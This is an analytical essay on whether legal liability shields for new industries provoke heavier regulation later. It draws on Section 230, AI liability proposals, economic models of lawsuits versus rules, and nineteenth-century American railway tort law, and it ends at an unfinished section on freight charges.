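# Do liability shields produce regulatory backlash cycles in emerging technologies?

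## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

A person injured by a company's product can usually sue under tort law. The duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others is called tort liability, and a liability shield is a rule that removes or limits that duty for a particular industry. The United States has shielded gun makers, airlines, vaccine makers, nuclear plant operators and websites, among others. Defenders of these shields usually argue that a young or essential industry could not survive the lawsuits, or would hold back useful products for fear of them.

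A common argument in technology policy is that liability shields end up hurting the industries they protect. Shielded companies grow careless or the people they harm go uncompensated, the public gets angry, and legislators impose stricter rules than the industry would have faced without the shield. Some versions add that the law later becomes more lenient again.

### Who makes the claim

People state the argument loosely, and some of its best-known versions are not about liability shields. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), by Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is typical. It describes a "common reform cycle" in which advocates promote a new tool, problems pile up, the public calls for intervention and policymakers respond with rules. West's examples are cars, television and the internet. He was complaining about missing oversight,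 at a time when Congress was considering a ten-year bar on state AI rules, and immunity from lawsuits plays no part in his cycle.

West drew on Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, whose 2023 book *Techlash* compares today's internet companies with the industrial barons of the late nineteenth century. According to West, the book argues that fast innovation combined with highly concentrated wealth leads the public to demand regulation. Wheeler's 2023 Brookings essay, *Big Tech won. Now what?*, also makes an argument about missing regulation. It blames "the absence of behavioral rules for new technology" for the abuses of that earlier age, which ended when the federal government passed antitrust and consumer protection laws.

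The writers who bring legal immunity into the argument cite Section 230, the 1996 US statute that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, come closest to the full claim. They credit the exemption with making the modern internet possible, blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children, and write that "the reaction has set in". They want Congress to avoid the same mistake with AI.

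Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also treats Section 230 as a warning, but expects nearly the opposite result. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), given to a Senate committee, he called the law's consequences "nearly uncorrectable once the industry matured". The immunity kept cases out of court, so judges never developed rules for platforms, and amending the statute required a political consensus that almost nobody could assemble. His earlier essay, *A New Section 230* (2025), argued more generally that if an industry is allowed to grow powerful without accountability, the political will to deal with its harms "will fail to materialize".

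Two warnings about the same statute, three months apart, thus contain opposite predictions. Perhaps both are right about different periods, and the shield held for decades before it began to weaken. But few large industries go thirty years without new regulation, so a theory that allows a thirty-year delay between shield and backlash fits almost any history. A late reaction supports the theory only if it has some visible connection to the shield.

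### Lawsuits after harm, rules before it

Tort law works after the fact, when someone who has been hurt asks a court to make the responsible party pay. In most cases the claimant must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, shows how narrow that inquiry tends to be. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were.

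Having to pay for harm gives companies a reason to prevent it, and a liability shield can weaken that reason. Suppose a plant has a 5 per cent yearly risk of an accident that would do $100 million of damage, and a better valve, which costs $2 million a year, would cut the risk to 1 per cent. The valve prevents $4 million of expected damage a year, so a company that must pay for all the damage will buy it. If a shield caps the company's liability at $40 million, the valve still prevents $4 million of expected damage a year but saves the company only $1.6 million, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it.

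Regulation applies before harm occurs. A drug company must win approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine, whether or not the medicine would have hurt anyone. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur* gives the examples of car mileage standards and junk food taxes, which penalise people for raising a risk even if no harm follows. Lawyers call this approach *ex ante* (before the event) and liability *ex post* (after it). Weil prefers liability for AI partly because rules made in advance require political agreement on how large a danger is, while a lawsuit needs only an injury. Government agencies can also fine companies after harm occurs, and a shield against private lawsuits need not block those fines. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists such fines alongside civil damages as ways to make companies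 bear the cost of harm.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, based the choice between lawsuits and rules on four questions: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. By these criteria, lawsuits suit the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. Economists generally treated lawsuits and rules as substitutes until Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that negligence law alone is inefficient under uncertainty and that safety rules can correct the inefficiency.

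If regulation can substitute for lawsuits, a legislature that takes lawsuits away has a sensible reason to add regulation. Heavy regulation after a liability shield may then be a planned exchange that involved no public backlash, so it isn't enough on its own to support the backlash claim.

### The kinds of shield

Liability shields vary considerably in strength. Most of the examples below come from *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020), a catalogue of US statutes that the Congressional Research Service wrote for Congress. The pandemic example comes from Grey's *Removing Torts*, a law article on when governments should grant such protection.

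| Kind of shield | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Courts must dismiss a whole class of suits | A 2005 US statute bars certain suits against gun makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their guns |
| Liability cap | Suits go ahead, but the total payment has a limit | Congress limited what airlines and aircraft makers could owe for the September 11 attacks |
| Safe harbour | Protection holds only while the protected party meets stated conditions | Gun owners gain some protection if they secure their weapons with a storage or safety device |
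| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law, sometimes including state lawsuits | The PREP Act, a US law for health emergencies, stops states from applying conflicting rules to covered medical products |
| Higher fault standard | Ordinary carelessness is no longer enough to win a case | Many state laws let patients sue health workers over emergency care only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
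| Compensation fund | A scheme pays injured people without a suit against the producer | A 1986 US statute sends people with certain vaccine injuries to a no-fault programme before they may sue |
| Judge-made doctrine | Courts themselves decline to impose liability | American courts long exempted charities and governments from many suits |

Real liability shields combine several measures. The PREP Act, for example, bars suits, displaces state law and sets up a compensation fund. For AI, Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) sorts the options into ordinary liability, immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, and no-fault compensation. The combination matters for the backlash claim because a fund can pay victims even while it weakens the producer's reason to take care. A shield with a good fund should therefore provoke less anger than immunity alone.

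Liability protection created by judges is the easiest kind to miss because no legislature votes on it. *The Domain of Torts* opens with a court explaining why a landowner's duty not to injure the neighbours had to give way to the needs of industry: "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." Whether such a ruling creates a shield depends on what the law would otherwise have been, which legal historians can dispute at length.

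A government's decision not to regulate differs from any of these. In a 1997 framework for internet commerce, the Clinton administration told governments to avoid undue restrictions and let the private sector lead. This held back agencies and legislatures but took away nobody's right to sue. Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, remembers the period fondly as one in which the courts largely worked problems out. Rinehart attributes the "techlash" that followed mainly to size, arguing that political trouble was bound to come once technology companies became big. The American internet received an immunity in 1996 and a hands-off policy in 1997, and its companies then became enormous. Anyone who blames the immunity for the later reaction has to separate its effect from those of the policy and the companies' size.

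Sometimes companies face few lawsuits without either a shield or a policy. Dean Ball, in the newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, describes an "implicit liability wall" around software: most tort law concerns harm in the physical world, and a claimant will struggle to prove that an intangible product caused it. No rule singles out software developers for protection, so this is not a shield, but it gives them much the same reason to take less care. If the backlash claim is right about incentives, industries in this position should also follow the pattern.

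### Five steps, and the evidence each one needs

The claim runs together several assertions that can be true or false separately.

1. The shield weakens companies' care, or leaves victims unpaid.
2. Harm or public anger builds.
3. Legislation follows.
4. That legislation is heavier than it would have been without the shield.
5. The law later swings back.

If a shield leads firms to take less care, the effect should appear in accident rates or safety spending, compared before and after the shield or with similar firms that lack one. If it leaves victims unpaid, the effect should appear in dismissed claims that would otherwise have succeeded. A shield against lawsuits that would have failed anyway changes little, so Grey wants legislatures to estimate how likely suits are to succeed before they grant one. Grey also finds that shields have generally reduced liability as intended, but that their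 drawbacks have been harder to measure, so good evidence on care is likely to be scarce.

Anger is easier to document, through polls, press coverage and hearings, but it has many sources. West cites a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of American adults had concerns about AI. Congress had given AI developers no general immunity, and Schonander and MacCarthy note the prevailing view that Section 230 does not cover what generative AI produces, so concern became widespread without a shield. Shields might also postpone anger. Grey points out that lawsuits expose bad conduct, and a company that nobody can sue may keep its failures quiet for longer.

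For legislation, a timeline shows only the order of events. Debates and committee hearings are stronger evidence, because legislators explain there what they are responding to. Often they are responding to a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that puts a subject on the political agenda. The question is then whether the shield helped cause the harm, shaped the response, or merely happened to be in force at the time.

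The claim depends most on the new rules being heavier than they would otherwise have been, and this is the hardest part to establish. Heavy regulation here means prior approval, or binding rules on design, operation or prices, backed by penalties. Duties to publish or report do not count as heavy. Fortune (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3261, that would make AI developers publish a safety plan and would set up a system for reporting serious incidents. Those provisions alone would be light regulation. The bill would also make developers liable for certain injuries to children, but this adds to tort liability and is not regulation in this sense.

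Even when the rules are plainly heavy, nobody can observe how the same industry would have developed without its shield. The best substitute is to compare it with the same technology in a country that gave no protection, or with a similar technology that had none. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) shows why this comparison is needed. It describes a recurring cycle in which "we marvel, then we fear, then we regulate". The Catholic Church first hailed the printing press as a "divine art", then demanded papal authorisation for new publications and drew up an index of forbidden books. In the 1950s, American comic book publishers adopted a strict code of self-censorship after Senate hearings and under threat of government regulation. Protection from lawsuits plays no part in either account. Dickinson argues for legal restraint and chose examples of overreaction, so we can't use them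 to estimate how often unshielded technologies draw heavy rules. But they do show that strict rules can arrive without a shield, so finding strict rules after a shield is very weak evidence that the shield caused them.

Europe can't serve as an unshielded comparison for the United States, because it adopted a similar exemption for online platforms soon after the United States did. Shavell argues that direct regulation suits activities whose accidents could cost more than a company can pay. Companies in those activities also have the most reason to ask for a cap on liability. Dangerous industries could therefore end up with both a shield and strict rules even if neither affected the other, so a fair comparison has to match industries by how dangerous they are.

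The earlier steps in the claim could all be true of an industry whose regulation never loosened, so the swing back needs its own evidence. A pendulum requires repeated movement from leniency to strictness and back again. The rival pattern is a ratchet, in which rules tighten after bad events and seldom relax. A Manhattan Institute essay on the courts predicts that the expansion of tort liability will ebb at some point, "like other tides in human affairs", but also reports that scholars see steady growth since at least the late nineteenth century. Such long growth gives little support to a pendulum, at least in tort law.

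### What counts as early

The argument is about industries that were protected when they were new, so a shield should count as early only if lawmakers or courts granted it at or near the start of commercial use. Commercial use is a better starting point than invention because, until a technology has customers, it can injure few people and there is little to sue over. Section 230 clearly meets this test. Carson told the Senate that in 1996 only 7 per cent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist.

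Many other shields fail the test. Grey observes that most of those in *Removing Torts* came in response to an event or a growing problem. Airlines had been carrying passengers for generations when Congress limited their liability in 2001, and gun making was older still. Such shields can help show whether protection breeds carelessness or resentment, but they are poor evidence about emerging technologies. Vaccines and medicines are harder to classify, because a very old industry may make a new product, and a shield can then come early in the product's life but long after its maker was established.

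### Two kinds of backlash

People use "backlash" for two separate reactions. One is heavy new regulation of what the industry does. In the other, lawmakers repeal or narrow the liability shield, or courts find a way around it.

Schonander and MacCarthy offer three signs that a reaction to platform immunity has arrived, but only two are reactions against the shield itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union has narrowed the legal protection of services that use algorithms on the material they transmit, and American courts have begun to allow claims that a platform's design was defective, which avoid the immunity for users' speech. The third sign is that governments in a number of countries are barring social media companies from serving children, which is heavy regulation of the activity.

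Only the bans on serving children are the kind of event the backlash claim predicts. When a court narrows an immunity, it moves the industry back toward the ordinary liability it would have faced without the immunity. That may hurt companies that built their business around the protection, but the liability is no heavier than what everyone else faces.

The two reactions can compete. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) criticizes some opponents of AI regulation for calling for AI companies to be held liable and then treating that liability as a reason not to regulate. Marcus wants both and thinks this reasoning is mistaken. But if legislators accept it, removing a shield would make heavy regulation less likely, and counting the two reactions together would treat that outcome as support for the theory.

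## Why might protection from lawsuits lead to heavier regulation?

The Manhattan Institute's *Regulation Through Litigation* is the transcript of a February 2000 conference where Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge who helped invent the economic analysis of law, warned about tort reform. He said that reforms meant to reduce the cost of accidents may instead take that cost away from entrepreneurs, whom he considered the only people able to judge how much safety is worth paying for. "Regulation follows," he added, and at first most people will be happy with it.

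Calabresi did not spell out why it follows. Economists and lawyers have supplied several reasons, and not all of them need an angry public.

### When lawsuits no longer reach the company

Shavell compared lawsuits with regulation on several points, two of which, knowledge and running costs, usually favour lawsuits. A company tends to know its own risks better than an agency does, and courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because nobody can trace a disease back to its factory. A liability shield strengthens the case for regulation because it makes a company harder to sue or limits what it can lose.

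Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this into formulas. A company spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care makes that sum as small as possible. A company that fears only lawsuits minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

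Here q is the chance that victims sue, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of harm and assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two sums are identical and the company takes the right amount of care. A liability cap replaces y in the formula whenever the cap is lower than the company's assets. Full immunity makes q zero, so the company does best by spending nothing on care.

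The regulator in the model can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all. Without lawsuits, the best standard is the one that suits a company of average danger, which makes safe companies spend too much on care and lets dangerous ones spend too little. Usually the best policy is to use both lawsuits and rules. As long as lawsuits carry a real threat, the more dangerous companies take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower one. Once the threat becomes weak enough, no company does more than the minimum, and the regulator should raise the standard to the level that would be best without lawsuits.

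Shavell's model gives a reason for heavier rules after a shield, but only up to the level that suits an industry nobody can sue. The model describes what sensible legislators would do. Real ones may act differently, although Shavell thought that societies' choices between lawsuits and rules were, broadly viewed, rational.

This reasoning doesn't apply if lawsuits did little to improve safety in the first place. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) pointed out that market forces and existing regulation also give manufacturers reasons to make safe products. W. Kip Viscusi, a Harvard economist, found that punitive damages, which juries add on top of compensation, had no effect on chemical accidents, toxic discharges or deaths from medical mishaps. On that evidence, a shield that removed only punitive damages would not reduce safety or leave a gap for regulators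 to fill.

The theory therefore fits best where companies endanger strangers, or expose customers to dangers they can't notice, and where victims were winning lawsuits before the shield. If the theory is right about an industry, we should expect the new rules to require the precautions that companies dropped after the shield took effect.

### Large damages are worth evading and small fines are not

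Shavell's emphasis on the ability to pay does not easily explain why the United States turned from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917. Companies that can afford to pay should need less regulation, and American companies had grown far richer in the late nineteenth century. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer 2001; journal version 2003) explains the change by dropping the assumption that courts can make a rich company pay.

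In one model, a company of size S can take a precaution that costs C per unit of size, or SC in total. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident from P1 to P2. If the company must pay a penalty F after every accident, it expects to pay P1 × F without the precaution and P2 × F + SC with it. Taking the precaution is therefore cheaper only if F is greater than SC/(P1 − P2). The same reasoning gives the smallest effective penalty under other kinds of law.

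| Kind of law | When the company pays | Smallest penalty that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After any accident | SC/(P1 − P2) |
| Negligence | After an accident, if it skipped the precaution | SC/P1 |
| Regulation | Whenever an inspector finds the precaution missing, which happens with probability p | SC/p |

Glaeser and Shleifer assume that an inspector is more likely to find missing safety equipment than its absence is to cause an accident. Regulation therefore needs the smallest penalty to work.

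Companies can also try to escape a penalty by intimidating officials, dragging out the case, attacking a judge's reputation or giving money to a judge's political opponents. If this costs X, a company facing a larger penalty will spend X to escape it, so X is the most that any law can make the company lose. If X is below SC/p, no law works and the government does best to leave the company alone. If X is between SC/p and SC/P1, only regulation works. Negligence law needs an X above SC/P1, and strict liability needs one above SC/(P1 − P2). Above that last threshold, strict liability beats regulation, because a regulator who can't tell companies apart also forces the precaution on companies where it does no good.

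Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $50,000 a year would remove the risk. Under full liability, the owner expects to lose $100,000 a year without the precaution, so the owner pays for it. A $20 million cap on liability reduces the expected loss to $20,000, so the owner goes without. The owner also goes without if there is no cap but spending $10 million on lawyers, delay and political pressure would defeat the claim, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of spending $10 million costs only $10,000 a year on average. Doubling the damages would change nothing in that case, since the owner would not pay them anyway. A yearly inspection with a $60,000 fine for lacking the precaution would lead the owner to adopt it, because the precaution costs less than the certain fine and spending $10 million to escape a fine of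 that size would make no sense.

These results hold only under certain conditions. SC/P1 is $50 million here, so only a cap below $50 million makes the owner careless. If an inspector would catch the missing precaution one year in ten, the fine must exceed $500,000. If the chance of detection is below 1 in 200 a year, the fine must exceed $10 million, and regulation fails just as the courts did. If the precaution helps only some plants and the regulator can't tell which, a rule requiring it is worth having only if it helps more than half of them.

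Courts deter small companies more easily than large ones. A plant one tenth as large, where the possible harm is $10 million and the precaution costs $5,000, gains nothing by spending $10 million to defeat a $10 million claim, so ordinary courts keep it careful. Glaeser and Shleifer think that American companies, including railways, grew too large for the courts to control because the cost of subverting justice did not rise with company size.

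Glaeser and Shleifer's argument supports the backlash claim less than it first seems to, because their companies escape payment by being large and powerful, without needing a legislature to shield them. An owner who can defeat any claim by spending $10 million gains nothing from a $20 million cap on liability. A formal shield therefore changes little under the conditions that, in their account, make regulation necessary. It matters in countries where courts do make large companies pay until a statute stops them. If Glaeser and Shleifer are right about a particular industry, its history should show large companies defeating the kinds of claims that small ones lost, followed by rules with modest but regular penalties.

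Companies can subvert regulators too. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, published in *Public Choice*, argues that neither courts nor regulators are better as a class and that the answer depends on how the particular institution works. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that regulators can fail, and describe a Russian anti-monopoly commission, founded in 1992, that could not stand up to large enterprises. It instead drew up lists of small ones, such as bakeries, whose owners often paid bribes to get off the lists. They argue that small fines give a company little reason to corrupt anybody, but fines recur. If a single campaign could subvert an agency for twenty years, it would save the plant's owner $1 million in precautions, so the owner would gain by spending anything less than that on it.

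The result also depends on when a company pays for its defences. Glaeser and Shleifer describe a company that builds its capacity to resist before any accident, but their formulas count X as a cost only when the company faces a penalty. An owner who had to spend the $10 million in advance, to fight a claim that would probably never come, would buy the $50,000 precaution instead.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, lawsuits become the better tool again as courts become harder to corrupt. They suggest this as one possible explanation for the deregulation of American trucking, airlines and gas transmission since the 1970s. But Viscusi had noticed that deregulation mostly concerned industries like trucking, banking and air travel, and that there had been no great demand for it in health, safety or the environment, where rules stand in for accident lawsuits.

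### Lost information and absent insurers

Lawsuits also reveal facts. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. *Discovery as Regulation* compares it to the power of government agencies to subpoena records. Gorga and Halberstam (2014) found that discovery in shareholder suits has kept regulators informed about changing practices inside companies.

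Lawsuits are often regulators' only source of information about hazardous products. According to Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, makers of such products whose activities fall outside certain listed duties need not produce any information about those products, and remain "essentially invisible" to regulators. Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, concluded that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers conceal what outsiders need to know. In an example from the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Drywall Revelations Courtesy of the Tort System*, a lawyer for Florida homeowners released emails between companies involved in building their houses, revealing something that federal regulators had either not found or not made public.

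A liability shield that ends discovery could lead to heavy regulation by keeping a danger hidden while more people use the product. When the truth comes out, there are many victims and a scandal. Legislators who know little about the risk can't tell safe makers from dangerous ones, so they may restrict them all. But the same secrecy could just as easily prevent regulation, because legislators don't act against a danger they haven't heard of. A case supports the backlash theory if journalists, doctors or foreign agencies uncovered the harm years after the company knew of it, and if investigators later found documents that a lawsuit would have exposed.

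The theory also depends on courts letting outsiders see what the lawyers find, which they often do not do. In an analysis carried by the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (2019), Reuters examined 55 very large product cases. In a handful of these cases alone, allegedly defective products killed or seriously injured hundreds of thousands of people after judges had let the parties file evidence of danger under seal. The plaintiffs' own lawyers filed the sealed material in nearly all of the 55, because secrecy begins early, during discovery. If a court was already keeping information from regulators, they lose little of it when a shield blocks the lawsuit.

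Insurers also supervise risk. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident can inspect the plant, charge careful owners less and turn reckless ones away. The plant owner with a $20 million cap has no reason to buy cover beyond $20 million, so no insurer has a stake in the other $80 million of harm. Only the government is left to supervise that part of the risk. This reasoning works only if insurers can observe precautions and price them. An insurer that charges everybody the same makes its customers less careful, and the public loses nothing when it leaves. Where the theory holds, insurers would set conditions for cover before the shield and stop afterwards, and regulators would then write similar conditions into law.

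Insurers sometimes withdraw before any liability shield exists. Epstein's *Products Liability* recounts that in April 1976 Congress authorised $135 million for mass immunisation against swine flu. The drug companies then found that they could not get comprehensive liability insurance. The threat was lawsuits claiming inadequate warning of the vaccine's possible side effects.

### Anger over unpaid harm

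Most people who speak of a backlash mean an angry reaction. *Anger and Regulation* (Tella and Dubra, 2014) models people who become angry when a company that has shown too little concern for its customers makes high profits. In the model, fining such a company can leave people better off even if its prices stay the same, because lower profits make them less angry. The model doesn't include lawsuits, but a liability shield plausibly makes people angrier, since the company keeps money it would otherwise have paid to the people it hurt.

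Glaeser and Shleifer's explanation also depends on public anger. By their account, regulation was the efficient choice years and possibly decades before it was adopted, and efficiency does not usually drive policy. They attribute the delay partly to the time it took for enough voters to suffer from the failure of the courts.

There is some evidence that people get angry when companies weigh safety against cost. Viscusi gave about 500 mock jurors cases about car accidents, in some of which the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. They punished companies that had done this analysis more harshly than those that hadn't, and companies that valued a life at $3 million more harshly than those that used $800,000. An owner who drops a precaution because a liability cap has made it unprofitable is making the same kind of calculation.

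Another of Viscusi's experiments suggests that a backlash may not require a shield, because an accident alone can change people's judgement. When he asked people whether to repair a railway track now or later, most chose later, but after he described the same track following a derailment, two-thirds of the jurors wanted punitive damages.

Calabresi argued that legislators hear mostly from people with a continuing interest in an issue, such as companies that pay damages and the lawyers who sue them. The injured are few at any given moment, and new laws usually apply only to the future, so victims have little to gain by lobbying. Courts are one of the few places where an individual victim has a chance to be heard, and a liability shield removes that chance. Unpaid victims may therefore be angry without affecting the law, unless they organise, the press takes up their cause or an accident is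 large enough to get legislators' attention.

Anger is also hard to separate from general discontent. Ali, Desmet and Wacziarg found in *Does Anger Drive Populism?* that angrier American counties had stronger preferences for populist candidates in 2016, but that anger had no separate effect once they controlled for other negative emotions and life satisfaction. They studied voting, not regulation, but their result is a good reason to distrust any account that attributes a new law directly to a bad public mood. Testimony to the committee that wrote the rules, from people whose claims the courts had dismissed because of the shield, would be much better evidence that the shield led to regulation.

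### Other ways to get a shield and then heavy rules

Companies may accept strict rules in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Viscusi wanted companies that had complied with regulations to have a defence in court. Todd Buchholz, the economist who moderated the panel, asked him whether industries would then want more rules to have more defences at trial. Glaeser and Shleifer noted that when juries were awarding enormous damages in the late twentieth century, companies sought the protection of regulation because fighting claims could cost them more than obeying the rules.

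A bargain should be fairly easy to recognise. The shield and the rules will appear in the same statute or come out of the same negotiations, the industry will support both, and there will be no wave of injuries in between. A bargain is a poor explanation if the two are separated by twenty years and a disaster.

The same perceived danger might also lead to both the shield and the heavy regulation. Companies that could cause a catastrophe can't insure against it, so they ask for a cap on liability, and the frightened public, as in Dickinson's cycle, asks for strict rules. If fear is the real cause, rules will be just as heavy for equally frightening technologies without a shield, and for the same technology in countries that kept ordinary liability.

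A shield could also lead to less regulation. Companies can spend the money they don't pay victims on lobbying and expansion. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a company that can pay a fixed sum to escape any penalty pays less per unit as its output rises, so it has a reason to grow, and size brings political power. Carson has a similar fear about Section 230. If this view is right, we would expect shielded industries to escape or delay the rules that comparable industries face, and bills to regulate them to keep failing.

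Even heavy rules would not quite refute that view. Dickinson argues that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that smaller rivals may be unable to comply. Bluesky, a small social network, stopped operating in Mississippi over the state's age-verification law. It therefore helps to know which companies asked for strict rules.

Finally, lawsuits may come before both the shield and the regulation. The swine flu manufacturers ran into trouble over feared lawsuits before Congress protected them. Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), another Reuters investigation, reports that corporate defence lawyers likewise responded to a wave of product suits by persuading overworked judges to keep evidence confidential and routinely seal filings. In such cases a harmful product leads to lawsuits, which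 lead companies to seek protection. Regulation that arrives afterwards may be a slow response to the original harm. The dates of the injuries and claims can help to settle this. If most of them came before the shield, the shield can't have caused them, although it may still have enraged people who were waiting for their cases to be heard.

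## Did courts' protection of the railways bring on federal regulation?

Congress never passed a statute protecting American railways from injury lawsuits. Any liability shield they had came from court rulings, which began within a few years of the first steam lines. Historians still argue over whether those rulings amounted to special protection, so the railways are an awkward test of whether liability shields produce backlash. But the record is unusually long, and it includes the first federal regulatory agency, the first federal law meant mainly to make work safer, and one of the best-known deregulations of the twentieth century.

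### What the judges decided

In the early nineteenth century, American courts in principle held people strictly liable for the injuries they caused. By 1870 the victim had to prove negligence. Gifford reports in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (2018) that legal scholars usually agree about this change, but not about its cause. By the end of the century, most courts also accepted that an employer who followed the custom of the trade had taken enough care.

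Injured workers had more to overcome. Friedman's *Work Accidents* describes how a railway car crushed the right hand of Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver on the Boston and Worcester line, in an 1837 accident. Farwell sued, claiming that other employees had carelessly left a switch across the track. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts ruled that a worker accepts the ordinary dangers of a job, including careless colleagues, and can guard against them as well as the employer can. Employers usually had to pay when an employee's carelessness hurt an outsider, but nearly every state adopted Shaw's exception for injuries to fellow employees, known as the fellow-servant rule. The rule may have suited a small workshop, but an engine driver might never meet the person who set the switches.

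Employers had two other defences. Under assumption of risk, a worker who knew about a danger and kept the job could not sue over it. Under contributory negligence, any carelessness by the victim defeated the whole claim, however badly the company had behaved. Companies could use this defence against the public too. In 1931 a Kansas court still refused damages for the death of a motorist at an overgrown crossing, although the train had sounded no bell.

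Courts also decided who paid for fires that railways caused. In July 1854 an engine set fire to the New York Central's woodshed in Syracuse, and the heat and sparks destroyed a house 130 feet away. New York's highest court ruled in *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co* (1866) that the owner could collect nothing, because the loss was too remote from the railway's carelessness. The court feared a liability "to meet which no private fortune could be adequate" (quoted by Glaeser and Shleifer). Illinois judges disagreed in *Fent v. Toledo, Peoria & Warsaw Railway Co* (1871), asking only whether a reasonable person could have expected the fire to spread that far, whether to the first house or the tenth. So the most striking protection that any court gave the railways depended on the state, and it led to no obvious regulation. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a study from the late 1970s,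 lists the federal railway safety laws passed up to 1920, and none of them was about engines setting fire to houses.

### What the victims received

Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, collected early twentieth-century surveys of what employers paid when a worker died. On average, about 44 per cent of families received nothing, with shares ranging from 22 per cent in Minnesota to 61 per cent in Illinois. The average payment, including families who got nothing, was 56 per cent of one year's earnings, although the lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. In one Pennsylvania sample, two-thirds of families had accident bills larger than the employer's payment.

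These samples leave out railway workers, so they show how the same legal rules worked in other industries, such as mining. Aldrich estimates in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that before 1908 a railway worker's death cost the company perhaps $200.

Low payments don't prove that courts favoured employers. In the studies of accident causes that Fishback and Kantor compiled, the employer was at fault in between 0.2 and 47.8 per cent of cases. Making employers pay only for their own negligence would therefore have left more than half of the families with nothing, so 44 per cent looks almost generous. The size of the payments is harder to excuse. A family with a sound claim should have received many years' wages, but in three of the four samples with detailed figures, fewer than 1 per cent of families received more than four years' wages.

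Much of the blame belongs to the difficulty of suing. A case could take four years, and the witnesses usually worked for the company and feared for their jobs. Most families settled. Employers still took the law into account. A Virginia coal company paid all 52 injured workers whose claims its lawyers considered sound, but only some of the 80 others.

### Was it a subsidy?

Morton Horwitz, a legal historian, argued that judges changed the law to subsidise new industries. Legislatures could have paid for railways out of taxes, but taxes start political fights, and a change in legal doctrine attracts much less notice. Lawrence Friedman, who also wrote about Farwell, made a milder version of the argument. He thought judges shared a widespread consensus in favour of railways with farmers and merchants who wanted to get their goods to market, and that there was no conspiracy.

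Gary Schwartz, a law professor, tested this by reading every tort opinion that the highest courts of New Hampshire and California issued in the nineteenth century, and later those of South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. He found little evidence of an earlier rule of strict liability that judges could have abandoned. He also found that courts were reluctant to let economic benefits excuse a railway's risks, and often avoided ruling that a victim had been careless. But he accepted that injured workers were an exception. In *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, Rabin (2002) thinks Schwartz mostly read the record correctly, but gave too little weight to the many rules under which a company owed the victim no duty, or only a limited one.

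The choice of evidence is a more serious weakness. Gifford points out that Schwartz's states did not include New York, Massachusetts or Pennsylvania, where much of the industry was. Appeal judges also see few cases, so a sympathetic supreme court is little help to victims whose cases never reach it. Thomas Russell studied early twentieth-century lawsuits against streetcar companies in California, one of Schwartz's two main states. Legal History Blog's *Russell on Streetcars and the Subsidy Thesis* (2023) reports that few cases went to trial, plaintiffs lost about half of their lawsuits, and the winners got very little money.

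Gifford offers a technological explanation as an alternative to Horwitz's, which is based on class. Locomotives injured people far more severely than horses had, so the total cost of accidents threatened to become enormous, but almost everybody wanted more railways. Judges weighed these concerns and settled on negligence. The difference between the explanations hardly matters for the backlash claim, because judges who relax liability for fear of discouraging a useful industry are protecting it, whether or not they favor the rich.

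A better reason for doubt is that the strict liability the railways escaped had seldom cost anybody much. Until states began to change their rules in 1848, the parties to a lawsuit could not testify in it, and courts generally forbade lawyers to work for a share of the winnings, so few injured people sued. Claims multiplied later in the century, even as the law became harder on victims. The evidence that courts shielded the railways is mixed for claims by passengers and neighbours, but it is strong for claims by workers, and Schwartz himself did not dispute it there.

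### Complaints about freight charges

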